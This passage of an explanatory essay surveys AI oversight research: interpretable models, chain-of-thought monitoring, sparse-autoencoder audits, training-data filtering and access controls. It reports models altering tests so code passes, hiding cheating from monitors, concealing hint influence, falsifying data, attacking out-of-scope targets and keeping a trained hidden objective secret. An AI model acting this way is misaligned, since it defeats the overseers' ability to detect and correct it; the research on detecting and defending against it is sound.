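Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks courts, hospitals and lenders should avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell.

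Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Her alternative has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS. Using fewer factors also reduces clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

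Rudin also uses COMPAS to show how an explanation can mislead critics. An approximation can reproduce a model's predictions while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

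The three-rule model may be unfair, because it treats young men more harshly than young women, but a defendant can see this and object. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate a readable alternative would be.

One of the two main arguments for explaining opaque models is that developers need explanations for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a medical model that predicts a diagnosis from the patient's ID number, a fault that is much easier to notice in a list of influential inputs than in the raw data. Rudin partly agrees. She describes a model that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the disease, and says that even a separate explanation would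 have exposed this. Developers can also check an explanation with further tests, so an unreliable one does less damage in debugging than in a courtroom.

The second argument is that explanations help people contest decisions. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that the smallest useful change differs from person to person, and that such an explanation does not help anyone consider facts outside the model. Still, the bank can check the explanation by rerunning the application with the lower debt, which makes it more trustworthy than an attribution score. The applicant learns how to get a different answer, but not whether the rule used to reject her was reasonable.

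For decisions based on tables of meaningful data, Rudin's argument for using simple models is the stronger one. She reports that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on such data, and later work on correlated inputs gives another reason to distrust rankings of what an opaque model relies on. Her proposal has greater drawbacks where simple models perform worse, and building a good simple model can take considerable expertise and computing time.

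Language models have changed the dispute, because nobody can replace a general-purpose chatbot with a simple set of rules. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly assume an opaque model and test which explanations help its users. To find out why a language model behaved as it did, researchers increasingly study its written reasoning and internal states.

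## Do a language model's written reasoning and internal states give warning of bad behaviour?

A chain-of-thought monitor, usually another language model, reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, mentions experiments in which AI systems altered a software test so that the existing code would pass. Anyone who checked only the result would see a passed test, but if a model writes that changing the test would be easier than fixing the code, a monitor can intervene before it does so. A model's internal states are much harder to read, but they may hold information that the model never writes down.

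### Why a model might write down its plans

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, give two reasons in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. The first is that hard tasks force a model to write down intermediate steps. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A later layer can send its results back to an earlier one only through the text the model writes. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can handle therefore has to go through the chain of thought, much as most people can work out 6 × 7 in their heads but need paper for 6,847 × 3,912.

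The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they don't need to, and some have written "Let's hack" before cheating. Developers have mostly rewarded reasoning models for their final answers without grading the reasoning, so training has put little pressure on models to make their reasoning look innocent. Further training can change this habit.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, what it writes may not reveal a harmful plan. Korbak and colleagues point out that the incriminating part of the plan may be simple enough for the model to work out internally, so that only the harmless part appears in the text. Some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning.

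### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

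The researchers also trained a model on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a high reward. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Hint tests detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, according to Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, so a single faithfulness score can miss a lot. These tests catch cases where the model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification for it. A model may also need the extra computing steps that come with writing, even though the words don't describe what it is computing. Researchers can test for this by changing parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer gets worse. Finally, the exact choice of words may carry information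 that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers test for this by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the original wording carried hidden information.

### What monitors catch

Monitors that read a model's reasoning have caught a great deal of misbehaviour, even though Chen and colleagues' figures make the chain of thought look almost useless for safety. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. For the two most common ways of cheating, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of cases, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was watching.

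Baker and colleagues then used the monitor in training, so that the model lost reward whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. Some of the cheating stopped, but in many cases the model kept cheating without writing about it. The monitor could no longer detect most of the remaining cheating, so a developer who looked only at its alarms would have thought the training had worked.

Korbak and colleagues say that less direct pressure, such as rewarding shorter reasoning or showing the reasoning to people who rate the answers, might have a similar effect. But they don't want developers to rule out all training on the reasoning, because some forms might make models reason more safely. They would accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour.

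Monitorability is a more practical measure than faithfulness, because a monitor can notice that a model is cheating without a complete account of the model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a monitor could answer questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a hint had changed its answer, which theorem it had used, or whether it had cheated. Their main score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

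Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not make models materially harder to monitor at the scale they studied. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes perform as well as a larger one and be easier to monitor, although it needs more computing power.

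A real incident provides some support for monitoring. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. This is the company's own untested judgement, but AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra also suggest that the reasoning would have been informative. In simulated cyberattack runs that AISI chose because misbehaviour was likely, Astra considered in every run whether its actions were within the permitted scope, and it still often attacked targets outside it.

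### When does the reasoning have to mention the cause?

The hint studies and the cheating studies partly measure different things. A model can adopt a hinted answer in a single step, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. To cheat on a complicated programming task, it may have to find the tests, work out what they check and write code that satisfies them. If it can't do all this without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can recognise the plan from the written steps, even if the model never explains why it chose to cheat. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites results from a test called MonitorBench that fit this explanation. Monitors did worse when an inserted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning.

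*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that monitors can fail even on tasks that require written reasoning. The researchers gave open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families difficult problems, including medical diagnoses, and varied details such as the patient's sex. They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without it. A model that meets this standard can't have settled on the answer before it started writing.

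The researchers then estimated how often a detail must have influenced the answer:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the chance that the model diagnoses correctly when given the detail, and p₀ is the chance without it. If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, R is 0.2, so sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers. If only 1% of the correct answers come with reasoning that mentions this influence, the monitorability score is 0.01 / 0.2, or 0.05 out of a possible 1.

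In the actual diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues explain that the reasoning may be necessary for one part of a task while the unmentioned detail affects another. For example, a model might need to write out a conversion of laboratory values but account for the patient's age in a single internal step.

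These omissions show that a subtle bias can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning, though they are not examples of misbehaviour, since using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is often good medicine. This matters more for detecting discrimination than for detecting an elaborate plot. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when the misbehaviour itself requires many consecutive steps of thought. Earlier experiments that probably met this condition found that misbehaviour could be monitored perfectly or almost perfectly, but few researchers have tested the idea.

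### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

If monitorability depends on what a model has to write down, it should fall as models learn to do more reasoning internally. This seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, and Astra more often writes nothing or almost nothing before it answers. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without written reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold.

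When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap between the two models largely closed on several tests. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on one where a patient's stated opinion could change the model's answer to a health question. In the health test, Astra's answers shifted with the patient's opinion, but its reasoning made them look independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed an influence that the model had disclosed to the user.

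Sometimes the problem was how the model worded its reasoning. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

Astra also has much more control over how it reasons. OpenAI tests this by asking a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, partly because it decreased with more post-training. Astra's control instead increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not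 cause this by grading the reasoning directly, but it hasn't found the cause.

When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could disguise long reasoning that a task required.

OpenAI released the model anyway, because it judged Astra to be better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. The real improvement might be smaller, because the monitor could have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. However, the serious category mostly covers conspicuous actions, such as deleting data or disabling a security control, and OpenAI's tests found Astra's actions easier to monitor than Sol's. The comparison is less reassuring for subtle misbehaviour, because the actions of an agent that deliberately does poor research can look the same as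 those of one that is simply bad at it.

### Will the reasoning stay readable?

Other developers are reporting similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. They also note that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Some reasoning is already hard for people to follow, and in a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language translations next to the original.

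A change in model design could remove written reasoning altogether. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped transformers", which can do more internal computation before writing each token. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this, and it is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might go further until nobody could read how their models reason.

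*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines what monitors would lose if models reasoned in internal states instead of text. In mathematics, a monitor reading written reasoning was as good as an activation probe at recognising when a model had relied on a hint, because the hint caused a visible mismatch in the working. When models reasoned internally, translating their steps into words and training monitors on the translations made up for the missing text in mathematics, but not in question answering.

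AISI had warned of this kind of decline before Astra's release. For the May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act. The report lists more than 20 ways this could happen. The experts disagreed about whether internal reasoning would replace written reasoning, and about whether developers could prevent harm by watching only what models do and blocking or reversing suspicious actions.

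UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a post about the report's findings, concludes that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. But it warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measures to make any decline visible:

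- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses
- how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning

None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, but at least one of them has reported each one. The companies use different tests, so readers can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor. Publicity may not be enough anyway. OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, received a lot of criticism and released the model without solving the problem.

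### What can researchers read inside a model?

If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will have to rely more on the models' internal states. The activation probes that some companies use as filters can detect only what their trainers chose to look for. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, are meant to break a model's internal state into recognisable parts without anyone specifying the parts in advance.

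Researchers need such a tool because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each internal state as a combination of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the internal state, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is its strength, which can't be negative. A common training method minimises

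‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features.

Suppose an internal state has two numbers, (3, 4), and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7, or the third alone with a strength of 5. Both options reconstruct the state exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. A real model's state has thousands of numbers, and the list may contain millions of features.

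Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. They can test the guess by strengthening the feature and watching how the model's behaviour changes. If strengthening a feature that seems to stand for flattery makes the model more flattering, the label is probably at least partly right.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, lists several ways in which sparse autoencoders fail. Some features never activate, and some duplicate others. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features, which makes it hard to treat any one set of features as the true contents of the model.

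Researchers have other tools for the same purpose. A "logit lens" converts the state at a middle layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there. An "activation oracle" is a language model trained to describe internal states in ordinary language. Its descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but like any language model's answers, they may be fluent but wrong.

### The search for a hidden objective

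Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such tools could expose a fault that nobody had described to the investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted would earn high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training. Its training data included made-up documents describing odd biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit those biases even when users would not want it to, and to avoid revealing this when asked.

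Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its weights, its training data and sparse autoencoders. All three found the objective, using a mixture of the autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed to find the objective.

The game shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but it gives little evidence of how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the teams that had them also had the training data. Documents in that data described in plain language what reward models supposedly favour, so a team could have found these descriptions by searching for the right words, without looking inside the model. The result is better evidence for giving auditors extensive access than for any particular tool.

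In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), which tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe on the model's raw internal state worked almost perfectly, even on types of request missing from its training examples. Detectors built from sparse-autoencoder features did worse, especially on these unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

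This test was somewhat unfavourable to sparse autoencoders, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples, conditions that suit a probe. Sparse autoencoders should be more useful when auditors don't know what they are looking for. A later benchmark tests that situation on a larger scale.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

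The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools used another language model to generate varied prompts, and the most effective of these raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles helped with 8 of the 14 behaviours. An attempt to make the models more honest by altering their internal states reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

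The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Marks and colleagues had planted their objective with documents, so their game may have been easier than it looked.

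AuditBench probably understates what people could do with these tools. Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator didn't use, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. A human expert, or a more capable model than Haiku 4.5, might do better. But a developer that wants to audit many models needs tools that work without a specialist studying each model for days, and the tools that read internal states can't yet do this. Taylor's summary of the AISI report (2026) likewise considers methods based on internal states too immature to compensate if chain of thought, which it ranks as the most informative signal available, becomes less informative.

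### What does a clean reading prove?

When a monitor finds a warning sign, investigators can usually check it without relying on the monitor. If a model writes that it will alter a test, they can see whether it did. If a feature suggests that a model favours chocolate, they can ask the model for a hundred recipes and count how many contain chocolate. Investigators can therefore use a tool with a poor overall record and still make a discovery that everyone accepts.

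When an audit finds nothing, investigators have to judge that result by the method's past success rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and audits it with a method that finds 58% of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. If the method finds just 20% of such objectives, the chance falls to about 8%. The developer has no good way to choose between these figures, because researchers have measured success rates only on faults they planted themselves.

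A chain of thought that shows no sign of bad behaviour is the strongest evidence of safety when the behaviour would need long reasoning that the model can't do internally. Korbak and colleagues warn that it is not strong evidence for a quick decision or a subtle bias, because the model may never write down the relevant thinking. If no feature for deception is active in the model's internal states, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the autoencoder may never have learned such a feature.

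Direct checks on behaviour can also be inconclusive. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo could count the false labels without interpreting the model's reasoning. But it had only three days for testing, and in 41.1% of samples at one setting, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

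## Do controls applied earlier prevent what the others miss?

Filters, audits and monitors have to detect a problem before they can stop it. Controls applied earlier would avoid this difficulty. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen can't explain the process from memory, whatever jailbreak somebody tries, and an agent with no route to the internet can't attack another company's servers. The two main early controls are removing dangerous material from the training data and limiting who may use a system and what it may do.

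### Taking dangerous text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch to test whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data would leave them durably ignorant of it. The team, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit EleutherAI, gave each model 6.9 billion parameters and trained it on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in which documents had been removed, so any difference in what they knew was almost certainly due to the filtering.

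The filter first searches every document for terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology and rare elsewhere. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the number of terms as about 6,000. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in without further checks. A classifier then reads the rest, because a word like "pathogen" also appears in harmless text, such as advice about covering a cough.

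For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers removed every document that the list of terms flagged, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in the final training phase, 50 billion tokens with more high-quality scientific text. The list flagged 9.36% of the documents in this phase, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so the filter removed 4.96% of the documents in this phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

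O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless by itself but useful background for making a weapon. When the questions did not list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, although EleutherAI notes a slight loss of general knowledge when the researchers relied on the list of terms throughout.

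To test whether somebody could put the knowledge back, the researchers retrained the models on papers about dangerous biology for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of them, trains a model to scramble its internal states when it starts to process a forbidden topic. It failed quickly even when the retraining used ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing about dangerous biology from Wikipedia and some from the papers, but after 10,000 steps they still scored below the unfiltered model.

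Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, made the stronger claim in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the model's scores rose with retraining, so it evidently had some basis for acquiring such capabilities. The paper is more careful and says that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms.

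*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run would also be cheap, at about $50 in computing time. The paper treats this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, which slightly overstates the result because the original attack never restored the model's full score. However, a longer run of 50,000 steps would probably still be affordable for anyone who can pay for 10,000.

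O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be finding the right text to retrain on. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting text that would help someone build a weapon might require scarcer expertise. This is plausible but untested, and they acknowledge that it is not well understood how the effort of collecting such text relates to what a model learns from it.

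### Looking it up instead

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it, because it contained the answer.

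A model trained on filtered data could still use the information it was never taught if it found that information with a search tool, much as a student who has never studied chemistry can follow a recipe from a library book. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied abstracts, but it no longer did so once the researchers had also retrained the models.

Filtering training data gives little protection against a dangerous procedure that is written up clearly on a public website. It may give more when the knowledge is scattered across hundreds of papers, since a model that does not know the subject has to find the right ones and work out how they fit together. Each abstract in the experiment contained a complete answer, so the experiment did not test this harder case.

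EleutherAI also sees an advantage in the result, because the developer of a closed model could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users.

### Filtering biological models

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have cited data filtering as a reason this is safe. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data.

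In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how well removing certain viruses from Evo 2's training data had worked. They retrained the model on related viruses. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that after 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted the missing kind of virus about as well as it predicted the harmless sequences in its original training data.

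The researchers also found that, without any retraining, an activation probe on Evo 2's internal states predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as one on ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 still had some of the dangerous knowledge. But ESM-2 is a different kind of model, so the comparison can't show how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. The predictions also correlated poorly with laboratory results, at only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse.

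Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at AISI, made the missing comparison by training their own versions of ESM-2, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. At the largest size, leaving out viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements, and barely changed predictions for other proteins.

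Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to filter even larger ones. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Filtered models therefore got about a third of the benefit of size on viral proteins and nearly all of it on other proteins.

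The averages don't show how much the effect of filtering varied between viruses. Most of the drop in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered models had predicted best. Predictions for the influenza family hardly changed, perhaps because the unfiltered models were already poor at them.

Retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance almost completely. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters increased the computation needed by a factor of three to six. If it kept rising at the same rate, undoing the filter on a model 100 times larger would cost very roughly $1,300 to $16,000. That forecast is weak because it relies on only two model sizes, each trained once, but a well-funded group could afford even the higher figure.

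O'Brien and colleagues were counting on the missing data being hard to find, but most of the sequences relevant to the protein study are in public databases. Filtering should last longer where the missing data is hard to find, so the results for protein models and language models are less contradictory than they look. Removing one family of viruses had little effect on how well the protein models handled the others, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that restricting access to the most dangerous sequence data could work better than relying on filtering to remain effective in a model that anyone can modify.

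### The dispute over closed models

Anthropic has tested filtering for its own models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced the margin above guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, with no loss of useful abilities. On a test where guessing scores 25%, a fall in accuracy from 34% to 31% would count as a 33% drop.

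Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and was not involved in BioRiskEval, later explained on X why the company decided against relying on training data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He accepts that filtering has one advantage over other safeguards, since a model that knows nothing dangerous is safe even if somebody steals its weights. But he says removing only text about weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Removing much more had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant cutting so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. He also expects filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers its Constitutional Classifiers, which it can update when a new jailbreak appears.

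Kyle O'Brien replied that Anthropic had not published the evidence. He asked whether the company had used a simple word list or a multi-stage filter, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, a step that had prevented most of the damage to useful knowledge in his own experiments. He also asked which tests it had used, and whether it had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Without these details, an outsider can't tell whether filtering failed or Anthropic tried a poor version of it.

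O'Brien also thinks the loss to science is avoidable. A developer could train a model on filtered data, give that version to more than 99% of users, and train a second version on the removed text for registered biologists. Maiwald and colleagues describe another way to get two models, in which training confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network that the developer can remove before general release.

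Each man's view suits the kind of model he works on, since a classifier can protect Anthropic's closed models but not the open-weight ones in O'Brien's experiments. Wei's point about tools is strong for closed models, and O'Brien's own experiment with the abstracts supports it. If a model can look up what it doesn't know, the developer needs a classifier anyway. O'Brien has the better argument for open-weight models, because a safeguard that costs $50 and some expertise to undo is better than one that anybody can delete. His complaint about unpublished evidence is valid for both kinds of model.

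### Can training data shape how a model behaves?

O'Brien and colleagues found much stronger evidence that filtering training data can limit what a model knows than that it can improve how the model behaves. In two earlier studies, researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data, then gave the models the usual safety training. These models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had learned from the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues further tested models from one of the studies and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by retraining.

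O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. The details of a laboratory procedure appear in few documents, and a model that has read none of them will struggle to reconstruct them. Insulting someone takes no special information, since a model can put an insult together from ordinary words, and it may need to have seen some insults to recognise what it should avoid. This explanation fits the results, but they offer it as speculation.

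Adding examples to the training data may improve a model's behaviour more than removing them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size with different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't eliminate them. The result is promising for earlier controls, but choosing the right action in a written scenario is much easier than behaving well for hours during a difficult task.

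The distinction matters for AI agents because their worst failures in 2026 came from what they did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used skills that also make a model good at fixing software, so a developer could hardly have filtered those skills out. To prevent such failures early, developers have to control what agents can access.

### Choosing who gets access

Managed access means giving the most dangerous abilities only to people the developer has checked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have programmes that vet users for advanced capabilities, and all three monitor account activity, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

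The Hugging Face attack showed why defenders need such programmes. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when the company tried to investigate, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. If the developer had already confirmed who the investigators were, it could have let them continue.

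But managed access protects the public only while there is no equally good alternative. The policy research organisation RAND tested several open-weight models and found that their biological abilities were comparable to those of leading closed models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". In cybersecurity, AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. On those figures, vetting users of a new closed model delays everyone else's access to its hacking abilities by about half a year.

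AI agents may also be able to rebuild a restricted tool. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the data used to train a biological AI tool, 12 hours on one chip, and either the full paper about the tool or only its abstract. The agents had no internet access. The researchers then compared the agents' versions with the original on one measure of performance for each tool.

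| Tool | Best agent's average score, with the full paper | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A closed molecular design tool | 100.7% of the original | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 109.5% of the original | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

The agents had much more trouble with RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it, but had submitted a table of known structures instead of a working tool. Two of Claude Opus 5's attempts reached about 60% of the original's score, although nearly all the proteins they produced were of a simpler type.

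All four agents averaged at least 99% of the closed tool's score, whether they had the full paper or only the abstract. Publishing less would therefore have done very little to protect such a tool.

These results don't show that an agent can copy every restricted tool for $20, because the agents had to match only one function of each tool and optimised for the exact measure the researchers would use. They also received the right training data, which an outsider might not have. ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 are public, so the agents may have memorised parts of their code. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused to take part, so in that case managed access to a tool depended on another model's refusal training.

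### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Snap's design applies this rule to its code-reviewing agent, which can only read a proposed change and comment on it. Isolation applies the same idea to the agent's surroundings by running the agent in a sandbox with few or no connections to other systems, so that its mistakes stay inside.

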